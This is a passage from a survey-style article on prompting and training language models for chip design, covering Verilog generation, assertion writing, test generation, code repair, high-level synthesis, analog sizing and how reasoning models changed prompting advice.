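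Some problems don't need a language model. *ChipCraftBrain* searches descriptions for phrases such as "Karnaugh map" and sends matching problems to the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest logic expression for a truth table. It solved all three Karnaugh-map problems in VerilogEval without calling a model. Three problems are a small test, but the algorithm is exact, so the remaining risk is that the program misreads the map.

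Waveforms are harder to use in prompts, because several circuits can fit the same one. *ChipCraftBrain* gives them to a dedicated agent, which lists the inputs and outputs at each time step and then decides whether the circuit is a counter, a state machine or combinational logic. *ChipBench*, a benchmark from January 2026, still found that the models it tested read waveforms poorly when debugging.

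### Building a large design from small modules

Nakkab, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rome was Not Built in a Single Step*, addressed designs that are too large to write in one go. A 64-to-1 multiplexer, for example, selects one of 64 inputs. Their method builds it from 2-to-1, 4-to-1, 8-to-1, 16-to-1 and 32-to-1 multiplexers:

1. The system takes a list of submodules from the user or asks the model to propose one.
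2. The model writes the first submodule.
3. If the user has supplied a test for this submodule, a simulator runs it and returns any errors for the model to correct.
4. The next prompt includes the finished submodules and asks for the next one on the list.
5. The model combines the submodules into the complete design, which goes through the same loop with its own testbench.

This resembles least-to-most prompting, in which each prompt contains the answers to earlier, easier questions. To save space, the prompts usually include the full code of the latest submodule and only the headers of the others.

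The team tested eight models on six designs, with ten attempts each. The table gives GPT-4's success rate in percent. "Flat" means the model had to write the whole design without a list of submodules.

| Design | Flat | Submodules listed by a person | Submodules listed by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-to-1 multiplexer | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| 5-to-32 decoder | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 32-bit barrel shifter (rotates bits) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
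| 4×4 systolic array (a grid of arithmetic units) | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| UART (a serial interface) | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| AES encryption | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The comparison between the first two columns is uneven. With the flat method, the model also received error messages from the simulator, but only for the complete design. With a person's list, the model received each submodule's name and ports, and a separate test for each. An engineer had therefore already done part of the design and testing, much as with Thakur and colleagues' detailed prompts.

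The last column is a fairer test of the prompting itself, because GPT-4 had to find the submodules without help and had no tests for them. Its average success rate rose from 15% to 37%, compared with 73% when people wrote the lists. The success rates for the barrel shifter and AES didn't improve.

Weaker models mostly failed at listing the submodules. In 20 tries at each of three simple designs, GPT-4 proposed the reference submodules 85% of the time for the multiplexer, 100% for the decoder and 35% for the barrel shifter. None of the other five models exceeded 25% on any of the designs. Zhou and colleagues had found that breaking a problem into parts was also the bottleneck in maths.

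Nakkab and colleagues also had GPT-4 design a 16-bit processor without human help beyond the opening request. The design took under 24 minutes, could be synthesized, and ran a short test program in simulation. Its instruction codes differed from those of the standard MIPS design it was meant to follow. GPT-3.5 needed a person to fix signal names and ask for missing parts, such as the control unit.

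The study didn't include a chain-of-thought baseline, so some of the gains could come from planning of any kind. Newer models also struggled with large designs. On designs made of several modules, *ChipBench* reported success rates below 22.22% when a model wrote only the top module and 0% when it wrote every module.

### Retrieved examples and imagined simulation

Ping, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HDLCoRe*, combined reasoning steps with retrieved examples, without using a simulator. Their method has five steps:

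1. A script checks the description for timing signals to tell whether the circuit is clocked. The model judges whether the task is simple or complex for it. Each of the four combinations has its own prompt.
2. A retrieval system searches five public datasets for similar tasks. It compares their overall purpose, their details and their module headers separately, then uses a slower model to rank the best matches.
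3. With these examples in the prompt, the model writes the module and a testbench.
4. The model goes through the testbench in writing and records what it thinks the circuit would output.
5. A script summarises this record, and the model revises its code.

The prompts for simple tasks contain little advice on hardware, because in early trials extra rules often introduced errors. Complex tasks benefited from more.

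The team tested Qwen2.5 models on RTLLM 2.0, which extends RTLLM to 50 designs. With one attempt per design, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 12% from the description alone, 20% with RTLLM's self-planning method and 40% with HDLCoRe. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 42%, 46% and 52%, respectively.

Self-planning had no retrieved examples, so these totals don't isolate the effect of the reasoning method, but an ablation measures each change separately. Replacing a simple chain of thought with the prompts for each type of task raised scores by 2 to 10 points. Retrieval then added up to 10 points for the smallest model, and the imagined simulation added 2 to 6. One design is worth two points, so the simulation step gained each model only one to three designs.

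A real simulator would be more reliable than the fourth step, because the model can misread its own code in the same way twice, and the same mistake may appear in both its module and its testbench. HDLCoRe is mainly useful where a simulator isn't available.

The benchmark includes a sequence detector, the same kind of circuit as the 101 example. Few or none of the models produced a working detector, even with all five steps. Classifying the task as "clocked" and "complex" was evidently no substitute for a correct state table.

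### From circuit type to pseudocode

*Abstractions-of-Thought* (DeLorenzo, Tieu and colleagues, 2025) asked for such a table directly. The model first classifies the circuit as combinational or clocked. For a combinational circuit, it chooses a suitable description, such as a truth table, a Boolean expression or a Karnaugh map. The model then fills in a template for that description and writes Verilog-free pseudocode describing what each line of the module should do. The final prompt contains the original task and all of these results.

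Every clocked circuit gets a state-machine template. For the 101 detector, part of it would look like this:

```
"transitions": [
  {"from": "B", "to": "C", "cond": "!x"},
  {"from": "C", "to": "B", "cond": "x"}, ...],
"outputs": [
  {"state": "C", "signal": "z", "value": ?}]
```

The transitions fit the template well, but the output doesn't, because the template has one fixed output value for each state and `z` in state C depends on `x`. Adding a fourth state for "just saw 101" would give every state a fixed output, but `z` would then rise only after the next clock edge, which is too late for this specification. The template also becomes long for circuits with many states. A counter from 1 to 10 needs ten states and twenty transitions, although its pseudocode takes eight lines.

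The table shows pass@1 on VerilogEval's human-written problems. In the last three rows, one model does the reasoning and another writes the code.

| Model | Description only | Chain of thought | Abstractions-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 46.2 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 46.9 | 49.7 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2 | 21.9 | 13.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.6 | 73.8 | 69.2 |
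| GPT-4o-mini, then DeepSeek-Coder | 46.9 | 50.4 | 51.5 |
| o3-mini, then DeepSeek-Coder | 46.9 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2 | 25.4 | 35.9 |

The method's lead with GPT-4o is too small to count as a real difference. The standard deviation of its score between runs was 1.7 points, and the 60.4% comes from its best configuration, which was chosen using the same problems. With all three stages, GPT-4o scored 59.7%.

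The chain-of-thought baseline was also rather weak. It used the same worked example for every problem, a D latch, which stores a bit without waiting for a clock edge and so is little help with most clocked designs. Abstractions-of-Thought used templates with their own examples, and its GPT-4o prompts totaled 3,236 tokens per problem, compared with 572 for the chain-of-thought baseline.

Small models lost accuracy because they filled in the templates badly. They improved greatly when a stronger model filled in the templates for them, and two of the three leads over a chain of thought are well outside the variation between runs. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 74.6% by writing the Verilog itself from the description, nine points more than when it passed its analysis to DeepSeek-Coder. Dividing the work makes sense mainly if the small model has to write the code for another reason, such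 as cost.

The intermediate descriptions also lost information. When GPT-4o saw only the filled-in template and not the original task, its score fell to 33.8%. With only the pseudocode, it scored 53.1%. Keeping the original specification in the prompt is therefore important.

### Moving the steps into training

Prompts have to supply these steps again for every problem. Researchers have instead trained models to write the steps unprompted, usually in two phases. In the first, called distillation, a stronger model writes reasoning and code for many problems, and researchers fine-tune a smaller model on the results. Before fine-tuning, software can discard answers whose code fails a simulation. VeriThoughts, a dataset from 2025, uses formal verification instead. Both filters check only the code, so faulty reasoning can remain in the training data if the code that follows it works.

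The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. VeriReason and CodeV-R1, both from 2025, apply it to Verilog. *Insights from Verification* (2025) uses a simpler variant that trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one with better testbench results. The paper reports gains for models of several families and sizes.

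Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RTLSeek*, describe a complete training process for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Testbenches are scarce, so they used them only in the last of three stages:

1. They fine-tuned the model on 5,167 descriptions with code that had passed synthesis.
2. They used reinforcement learning on 3,570 descriptions without testbenches. The model had to write several designs for each and earned rewards for valid syntax and for variety.
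3. They continued on 829 problems with verified solutions, from VerilogEval and similar sources, and added a reward for passing the testbench.

One round of the third stage works as follows. The model receives a description and writes a group of responses, each with its reasoning and one or more modules. A parser checks the syntax and turns each module into a tree, so that a script can recognise designs that differ only in their signal names. A simulator runs the testbench. Each response then receives a total reward:

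R = R_syntax + R_function + R_variety + R_context

The first two terms are 1 if at least one module in the response compiles or passes the testbench, and 0 otherwise. R_variety is the number of different designs that compile plus the number that pass. R_context depends on the format and length of the reasoning. If the first three terms add up to more than 4, shorter reasoning gets a higher reward. Otherwise, shorter reasoning gets a larger penalty, which pushes the model to think longer about problems it has not solved.

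Suppose one response contains two different designs that compile, one of which passes. It scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Another response contains a single design that compiles but fails, and scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If both have the right format and reasoning of average length, R_context adds 1 to the first and 0 to the second, for totals of 6 and 2. The training method, GRPO, compares each total with the group's average, here 4. It raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the second, while limiting how much the model can change in one update.

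Oddly, this formula gives a single correct design 4 points before R_context but gives 5 to four different designs that all fail the testbench. The team adjusts the balance between correctness and variety during training, which may reduce the problem.

The table shows results on RTLLM in percent, except for the number of designs.

| Version | Designs per prompt | Prompts with at least one working design | Designs that work |
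|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 3.22 | 76 | 40 |
| Without the variety reward | 1.70 | 55 | 35 |
| Without stage 2 | 2.42 | 45 | 28 |
| Without stage 3 | 4.14 | 32 | 15 |
| Stage 1 only | 1.15 | 23 | 15 |

Testbench feedback (stage 3) mattered most. Without it, the model wrote more designs than any other version, but only 15% of them worked. The variety reward raised the share of working designs by five percentage points. Its effect on the middle column was much larger, mostly because it gave the model nearly twice as many chances per prompt.

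The untrained Qwen model scored 32% on the middle measure, and DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 65%. RTLSeek's 76% looks slightly better than CodeV-R1's 73%, but CodeV-R1 wrote only one module per prompt. An engineer using RTLSeek still needs a testbench to find the working design among the roughly three it writes.

Huang and colleagues trained a model to write its three-part summary before the code. Their reinforcement learning rewards the summary separately, according to how much probability the model gives to the reference code after reading it:

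reward = exp( (1/L) Σ log p(token i of the reference code | description, summary, earlier tokens) )

Here L is the length of the reference code in tokens. A summary that leaves out the bubble on the AND gate would make the correct code less likely and so receive a lower reward. A second reward compares the outputs of the generated module with those of the reference.

Their figures for CodeV-R1 and their own model, both with 7 billion parameters, separate the two phases of training:

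| Model | VerilogEval human, pass@1 | RTLLM, pass@1 | RTLLM, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV-R1 after distillation | 65.7 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| CodeV-R1 after reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 72.9 | 86.1 |
| QiMeng-CRUX after fine-tuning | 63.2 | 49.0 | 64.1 |
| QiMeng-CRUX after reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 82.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on RTLLM by about 15 points for both models, but by only two to four points on VerilogEval. CodeV-R1 overtook DeepSeek-R1 on RTLLM with about a hundredth of the parameters, but stayed well behind it on VerilogEval.

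The two models seem to have improved in different ways. With ten attempts per problem, QiMeng-CRUX scored 72.0% on RTLLM before reinforcement learning and 71.5% after it. The training made the model more often correct on problems it could already sometimes solve, but didn't increase the number it could solve. CodeV-R1's pass@5 rose by ten points, so it probably learned to solve some designs it couldn't solve before.

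## 2023-2026: Verification, repair, high-level synthesis and analog circuits

Once a module exists, engineers still have to show that it works. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60 to 70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip. Researchers have tried few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting on this work too, but with different kinds of examples, which may pair a sentence with a formula or a faulty line with its repair.

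### Turning a sentence into an assertion

An assertion is a formal statement of what a circuit must always do. The model receives a rule in English and has to write it in SystemVerilog's assertion notation, so that a simulator can watch for violations or a formal tool can try to prove that none can occur. Take the rule "if `busy` is not 1, `done` must be true four cycles later":

```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
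  (busy !== 1'b1) |-> ##4 done);
```

The arrow `|->` means that whenever the left side holds, the right side must hold, starting in the same cycle. `##4` delays the check by four cycles. Another arrow, `|=>`, starts the check one cycle later than `|->`, and models often use one where the other is needed.

*FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how seven models wrote this rule with other signal names. Four wrote it correctly. The smaller of two Mixtral models wrote `##[1:4]`, which accepts the second signal in any of the next four cycles.

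The rule is one of a set of 300. To build the set, a program generated random assertions, GPT-4o described them in English, and a second model and then people checked the descriptions. A commercial formal tool checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to the original assertion. The table gives results, in percent, for prompts with no examples and prompts with three fixed examples.

| Model | Valid syntax, no examples | Valid syntax, three | Equivalent, no examples | Equivalent, three |
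|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 93.7 | 43.0 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.7 | 88.0 | 13.7 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.3 | 83.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 88.0 | 32.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 92.0 | 30.3 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.3 | 86.0 | 33.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 84.0 | 32.0 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.3 | 82.7 | 18.7 | 24.0 |

Seven of the eight models wrote equivalent assertions more often when given examples, and the average gain across all eight was about eight points. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, which mostly failed on syntax when it had no examples, the average gain is about five points. The prompt without examples still contained one short assertion to show the layout, so the comparison measures only what complete question-and-answer pairs add.

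Llama 3.1 8B did worse with examples. In one problem, it had to test whether a signal contains an odd number of ones. Without examples, it correctly used `$countones`, which counts the ones, but with examples it used `$bits`, which returns the signal's width.

One of the three examples also seems to be wrong, and a model that follows it would learn to use the wrong implication operator. Its sentence describes a signal that will be high on the next clock edge, but its assertion uses `|->`, which checks the same cycle.

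Wan, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *FVRuleLearner*, reran both prompts on GPT-4o and two newer models. They used 60 of the random assertions and 200 assertions from open-source designs. The table shows the percentage of equivalent answers.

| Model | Random, no examples | Random, three | Open-source, no examples | Open-source, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 43.3 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.3 | 46.7 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
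| o3-mini | 45.0 | 48.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

The examples gave no consistent gain here. Wan and colleagues also tested a third, much smaller set of assertions that engineers had written. In all nine comparisons, examples brought the wording of the answers closer to the reference, but they made the answers correct more often in only three. Kang and colleagues had already found almost no correlation between similarity in wording and correctness.

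Most of the remaining errors concerned timing. Wan and colleagues classified 103 wrong assertions generated with three examples in the prompt. Of these, 64 involved the two arrows and 2 involved ordinary Boolean logic.

### Rules instead of examples

Wan and colleagues' own method turns such mistakes into written rules:

1. The model writes an assertion for a training sentence that comes with a correct answer.
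2. If the two differ, the model works through questions about the operators involved and derives a rule for correcting the mistake.
3. The system keeps this reasoning only if the model, when given the rule, writes an equivalent assertion.
4. For a new sentence, the model makes a first attempt. The system then retrieves reasoning from similar sentences that used similar operators, and the model adapts the rules to the new signals.

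A general rule might be to match the intended timing, while an operator-level rule specifies which implication arrow to write. On the 60 random assertions, o3-mini scored 48.3% with the three fixed examples, 66.7% with general rules, 71.7% with operator-level rules copied unchanged from training, and 78.3% when it adapted those operator-level rules. Copied rules sometimes refer to signals that the new design doesn't have.

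The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because they were derived from up to 240 solved problems produced by the same generator as the test problems. The gain is still large, and it came where the fixed examples had helped little. An example shows which arrow is correct in one case, but the model has to infer the reason.

### Security assertions

In an earlier study, *(Security) Assertions by Large Language Models*, Kande, Pearce and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt much more, but mainly on one model. They had Codex write assertions to detect security flaws in ten small designs, one of which was a register that must not change while it is locked. They varied the example, the description of the wanted assertion, the surrounding design code and the sampling settings, which gave 2,268 combinations, each with ten answers per design.

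For the locked register, the most detailed example and a correct answer look like this:

```
// example
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  ($past(w_en) == 0) |-> (r_en == $past(r_en)));

// correct answer
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  ($past(lock) == 1) |-> (data == $past(data)));
```

`$past` gives a signal's value in the previous cycle. The model only has to replace the names and change a 0 to a 1.

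With this kind of example and an equally detailed description, 72.2% of the assertions were correct. A simpler example with the same description gave 39.2%, and prompts without any example averaged about 5%. Some of the failures without an example occurred because nothing in the prompt indicated that Codex should write an assertion rather than more design code.

These percentages count only assertions that compiled and ran to the end of the simulation, and only 36% of Codex's answers compiled. Across all prompts, 26.5% of the assertions that ran were correct, or about 9% of all those Codex wrote. The best single combination scored 93.6%, but it produced only 100 assertions, including those that didn't run.

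Including design code in the prompt helped little when the description was detailed. Codex scored 48.8% both with the correct design and with no design. The description already named the signals and gave the timing. An engineer who can supply that description and a nearly identical example has already identified the security requirement, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model can identify one itself.

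### Assertions from the design alone

In a harder version of the task, the model sees only Verilog code and must suggest assertions that hold for it. In *AssertionBench*, Pulavarthi, Nandal and colleagues (2024) gave four models one or five examples, each a small circuit with up to ten proven assertions. The 100 test designs were up to twenty times longer than the example circuits.

Going from one example to five doubled GPT-3.5's share of valid assertions and raised GPT-4o's by a factor of 1.2. Llama 3 70B's share fell from 31% to 24%, and the model sometimes began writing in another programming language, such as Java. Pulavarthi and colleagues think that Llama could copy the narrow range of notation in a single example but couldn't handle the greater variety in five.

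No model averaged more than 44%, even though GPT-3.5 had first corrected the syntax of the answers. The score also doesn't measure whether a valid assertion is useful. An assertion that follows directly from one line of the code will hold even if that line is a mistake.

### Writing tests

In test generation, the model writes either the inputs alone or a complete testbench, including the part that checks the outputs.

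*LLM4DV* (2023) uses a language model to generate test inputs. The prompt includes a coverage plan, which lists the situations that the tests should reach. For the 101 detector described earlier, a plan might include an overlapping match and a reset halfway through a match. To reach the overlapping match, the model has to infer a sequence such as 10101. The paper evaluated six models on 3,883 situations across eight devices.

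*Large Language Models (LLMs) for Verification, Testing, and Design*, by Jha, Hassan and colleagues, reports that a prompt combining four techniques did better than constrained random testing on three modules. Constrained random testing draws valid inputs at random, so the result shows that a model can target particular situations. It doesn't show which of the four techniques helped.

*VerilogReader* (2024) adds an explicit reasoning step. In each round, the system gives the model the lines of the design that no test has reached yet, and the model answers in ordinary language before it writes new inputs. The system also rewrites the simulator's coverage report, because the usual format makes the model search for the untested lines. Jha and colleagues note that the advantage over random testing holds only for designs the model can understand.

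AutoBench writes the whole testbench, and its chain of steps is fixed:

1. Decide whether the circuit is combinational or clocked.
2. Write a specification for the testbench.
3. List the scenarios to test.
4. State the rules for correct outputs in Python.
5. Write the driver, which feeds in the inputs, in Verilog.
6. Write the checker in Python.

*LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) explains that the checker is written in Python because models write Python more reliably than hardware languages. The survey reports that AutoBench improves pass@1 by 57%. This must be a relative gain, since AutoBench's overall pass rate in the survey is 52.18%. The gain could come from the planning steps or from the change of language.

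CorrectBench, a successor, reached 70.13% by running the testbench on several imperfect designs that the model writes from the same specification. If most of the designs fail the same scenario, the testbench is more likely to be at fault, and the model revises it. This resembles self-consistency, with simulation results in place of final answers, and it fails in the same way if the model misreads the specification every time.

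### Repairing faulty code

In repair, the model receives faulty code and has to return a working version. The compiler reports some faults, while others appear only when the circuit runs.

RTLFixer (2023) deals with the first kind. It alternates reasoning with calls to a compiler:

1. The model reads the code and the error message, and writes down what it thinks is wrong.
2. It looks up expert advice on that type of error. For an output wire assigned inside an `always` block, for instance, the advice could be to declare the output as a `reg`.
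3. It changes the code and compiles it again.
4. If errors remain, it goes back to the first step with the new message.

Jha and colleagues report that this corrected 98.5% of syntax errors. They also report 98% for GPT-4 with a simpler one-shot prompt, so the loop mainly helped weaker models.

Faults in behaviour are harder to find. Jha and colleagues describe another system that retrieved relevant context for bugs planted in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. It repaired four of five types. It did not repair the fifth, a constant with the wrong value, which is easy to miss because the code around it can look normal.

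Peng, Cui and Jin (2026), in *VeriRepair*, moved the reasoning into training. They took about 6,500 working designs and had a language model insert faults, mostly in places that affect the circuit's behaviour, such as state transitions. The model then wrote four steps for each repair: where the fault is, what the code does now, how that departs from the intended design, and which change follows from this. A typical pair from the resulting 13,000 is:

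```
faulty:    if (en) y = d;
repaired:  if (en) y = d;
           else y = '0;
```

The faulty line doesn't say what `y` should be when `en` is 0, which would create a latch in combinational logic. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on the repairs and the reasoning, giving both equal weight:

total loss = 0.5 × loss on the repaired code + 0.5 × loss on the reasoning

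When the trained model receives a new fault, the system can also add similar fault-and-repair pairs to the prompt as examples. The table gives the percentage of faults that the model's first answer repaired.

| Training | No retrieved examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | – |
| Repaired code only | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| Repaired code and reasoning | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Reasoning added 16 points without retrieved examples and 20 with them. Retrieved examples added 7 points without reasoning and 11 with it. Each therefore helped more when combined with the other, perhaps because a model that has learned to explain repairs can better judge which part of an example applies to the new case.

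The result also depended on how the system chose the examples. It was 69.0% when the system compared only the text of the code, and 73.1% when it also compared the syntax tree, which records how the statements are nested. Dropping weak matches raised this to 76.6%, so in this case leaving out some examples worked better than including them.

The study doesn't separate the benefit of training on the reasoning from the benefit of writing it out before a repair. Writing it out was what mattered in Nye and colleagues' scratchpad experiments. The faults are also artificial, and the fix in at least one published pair has no effect. It changes `a + b & c` to `(a + b) & c` to correct the order of operations, but Verilog already does the addition first. A model may find such planted faults easier than engineers' real mistakes.

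### High-level synthesis

High-level synthesis turns C-like code into RTL. The model has to write or rewrite a program so that the synthesis tool accepts it and builds an efficient circuit, which often means adding directives:

```
for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++) {
  #pragma HLS UNROLL
  sum += a[i] * b[i];
}
```

Ordinary C compilers ignore the directive. A synthesis tool treats it as a request for separate hardware for each pass of the loop, which can mean four multipliers instead of one used four times. An example in the prompt can show where the directive goes. Deciding whether to use it takes some reasoning, because four multipliers save no time if the memory can deliver only one pair of numbers per cycle.

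Fu and colleagues' accelerator modules, described earlier, were code of this kind, and most of the gain came from the first example. Their experiment did not test chain-of-thought prompting separately.

Zheng and colleagues name two later systems, C2HLSC and HLSPilot, that use language models to transform and optimise such programs. Language models can also repair them. Jha and colleagues describe a collection of more than 1,000 programs for high-level synthesis, each with up to 40 planted bugs, that could supply training data and examples.

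### Analog circuits

Analog circuits work with continuous voltages and currents, so a design with the right components, correctly connected, can still fail because one transistor is too narrow. A language model may have to choose and connect the components, or size them to meet targets for gain, speed and power.

*AnalogCoder* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addressed the first task by having models describe circuits as Python programs, which software can simulate. The system gives the model prompts written for analog design, returns errors for the model to correct and saves working circuits for reuse. With GPT-4o it completed 20 of 24 designs, five more than GPT-4o did alone. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the prompts contributed.

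In the second task, an example can be a measurement instead of a solved problem. A prompt for sizing a simple amplifier might contain these invented results:

```
width (µm)   current (µA)   gain (dB)   power (mW)
    10            50            38          0.09
    20            50            41          0.09
    20           100            38          0.18
```

Suppose the target is a gain of 44 dB at no more than 0.09 mW. In the measurements, doubling the width seems to add 3 dB and doubling the current seems to subtract 3 dB, so a model could try 40 µm at 50 µA. A simulator then calculates the actual gain, and the result becomes the next example. The model is estimating a numerical relationship from a few points rather than learning a notation, and that relationship may not hold outside the range those points cover.

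### Notation and timing

Examples helped most when a model could not yet produce the required form. Gemini 1.5 Pro's valid assertions nearly doubled with examples, and Codex rarely wrote a correct assertion unless the prompt included one. Results for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o3-mini suggest that a fixed set of examples helps less once a model can already write the notation.

Explicit rules helped with a different problem, choosing between the current cycle and the next. In repair, training on reasoning helped more than retrieved examples did. Both results come from systems that learned from many solved cases, so they don't show that an instruction to think step by step would have the same effect.

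The evidence on test generation is weaker. LLM4DV's comparison with random testing doesn't isolate the effect of its prompt, and AutoBench changed both the steps and the checker's language. Measuring what the steps contribute would require removing only the written plan and keeping the model, the language and the simulator feedback the same.

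## 2024-2026: Models that reason without being asked

Most of the methods described so far get a model to reason by asking for steps or showing them in examples. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that wrote a long chain of thought before answering, without being prompted to do so. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and published its weights and a description of its training.

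### How training produces the reasoning

Developers train such models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly maths problems with known results and coding tasks with tests. DeepSeek used GRPO, the method that RTLSeek later applied to Verilog. The main reward depends on the final answer, so reasoning becomes more common only because it leads to right answers more often. Suppose a model works a problem out in 10% of its responses and answers at once in the rest, and is right 80% of the time with working and 20% without. Of 100 responses, 8 with working and 18 without would be correct. If the model learned to imitate only its correct responses, 8 in 26, or 31%, of its next responses would include working. The ratio of worked to direct responses grows fourfold each round, so the share would reach 64% after the second round and 88% after the third. GRPO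 changes the model in smaller steps, but it also makes working more common.

Because this training changes the weights, the model writes out steps even when the prompt contains only a question. Users now control the amount of reasoning mostly through a setting, which OpenAI calls reasoning effort and offers at levels up to `max`. The reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI hides from the user but bills as output. If a response reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the user pays but gets no answer. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests that switch reasoning off.

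### What developers now advise

DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts consistently lowered R1's performance, and recommended describing the problem without examples. The finding is hard to assess because DeepSeek did not state how many prompts it had compared, as Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) note in a table of published claims about prompting in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*.

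Other developers disagree about whether prompts should include examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, recommends starting without them, while Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* and Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* also favour examples. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives no advice on few-shot or chain-of-thought prompting. The table compares the guides as they stood between May and December 2026.

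| Guide | Solved examples | Asking for reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Only if a prompt without them falls short | Avoid |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 | No advice | No advice |
| Anthropic, current Claude models | Recommended | A fallback for when thinking is off |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | Always | Generally unnecessary |
| Google Cloud, Gemini thinking models | Recommended | Only if general instructions fall short |

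The guides agree more about reasoning steps, although Google's template for Gemini 3 ends with "Remember to think step-by-step before answering." Anthropic finds that a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a plan written by a person. Some Claude models may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning.

Asking a model not to reason has become unreliable too. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, Claude Fable 5.2 still reasoned when told to answer without deliberating. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

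The main reason to include examples now is to control format and style. In one of Google's demonstrations, Gemini is asked to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms. It picks the longer one when given no examples, and the shorter one after two examples in which the shorter explanation is chosen. A Google Cloud demonstration shows the limits of this. The prompt contains two geography questions with two-word answers, followed by a question about the world's longest river. The model copies the format and answers "Amazon River", although most reference works name the Nile.

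OpenAI warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions can worsen results, and Google warns that too many examples can make a model copy them too narrowly. Anthropic also uses examples to guide the model's reasoning, and suggests giving each one as a problem, a method and an answer. In 2025, it had suggested writing sample reasoning into the examples, but added that the model might do better if left to think in its own way.

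These guides are advice from companies about their own products, and they include few measurements.

### A test on hard science questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured how much it still helps to tell a model to reason. They gave eight models 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and ran every question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. The table gives the change in average accuracy from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt for six of the models.

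| Model | Type | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 |

The reasoning models took 20 to 80% longer with the step-by-step prompt, for a change of about three points in either direction.

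The instruction also made some models less consistent. With it, the number of questions, out of 198, that Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary model, answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2%. This measure matters to anyone who needs a correct answer every time, but it is strict, since a model that is right 99% of the time on a question has only a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row.

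Both o3-mini and o4-mini used their built-in reasoning even with the direct prompt, so their gains of about three points measure only the effect of the extra sentence, not the contribution of the reasoning itself.

When Meincke and colleagues asked a question without saying how to answer it, the ordinary models also usually wrote a short chain of thought first. Telling them to answer directly could therefore lower their accuracy by suppressing this reasoning.

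### Worked examples against a bare question

Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that in strong models such as Qwen2.5, worked examples with reasoning gave no improvement over a plain instruction to reason step by step. In August 2026, Pushkin and colleagues, whose results for Mathstral and Llama appeared earlier, reached a similar conclusion about maths problems.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B show how much these comparisons depend on reading the answers correctly. The worked examples came from GSM8K's training set, where each solution ends with four hash signs and the answer. In the first scoring, a script looked for this pattern in Qwen's output. In the second, Qwen received its own solution and had to state the final number. The table's two columns show both scores for the same solutions.

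| Examples in the prompt | Correct according to the script (%) | Correct when the model states the number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

The 16 examples taught the model to write hash signs, while its maths got slightly worse. The script's results alone would suggest that the examples had taught it to solve grade-school maths.

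With no examples, Qwen scored 88.6% from the question alone and 90.9% with "Let's think step by step". Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen reached at most 83.4% with examples from the dataset, but the table above, which uses their figures, includes a score of 87.6%. Using examples could therefore have lowered Qwen's score by as little as one point, compared with almost ten for Mathstral.

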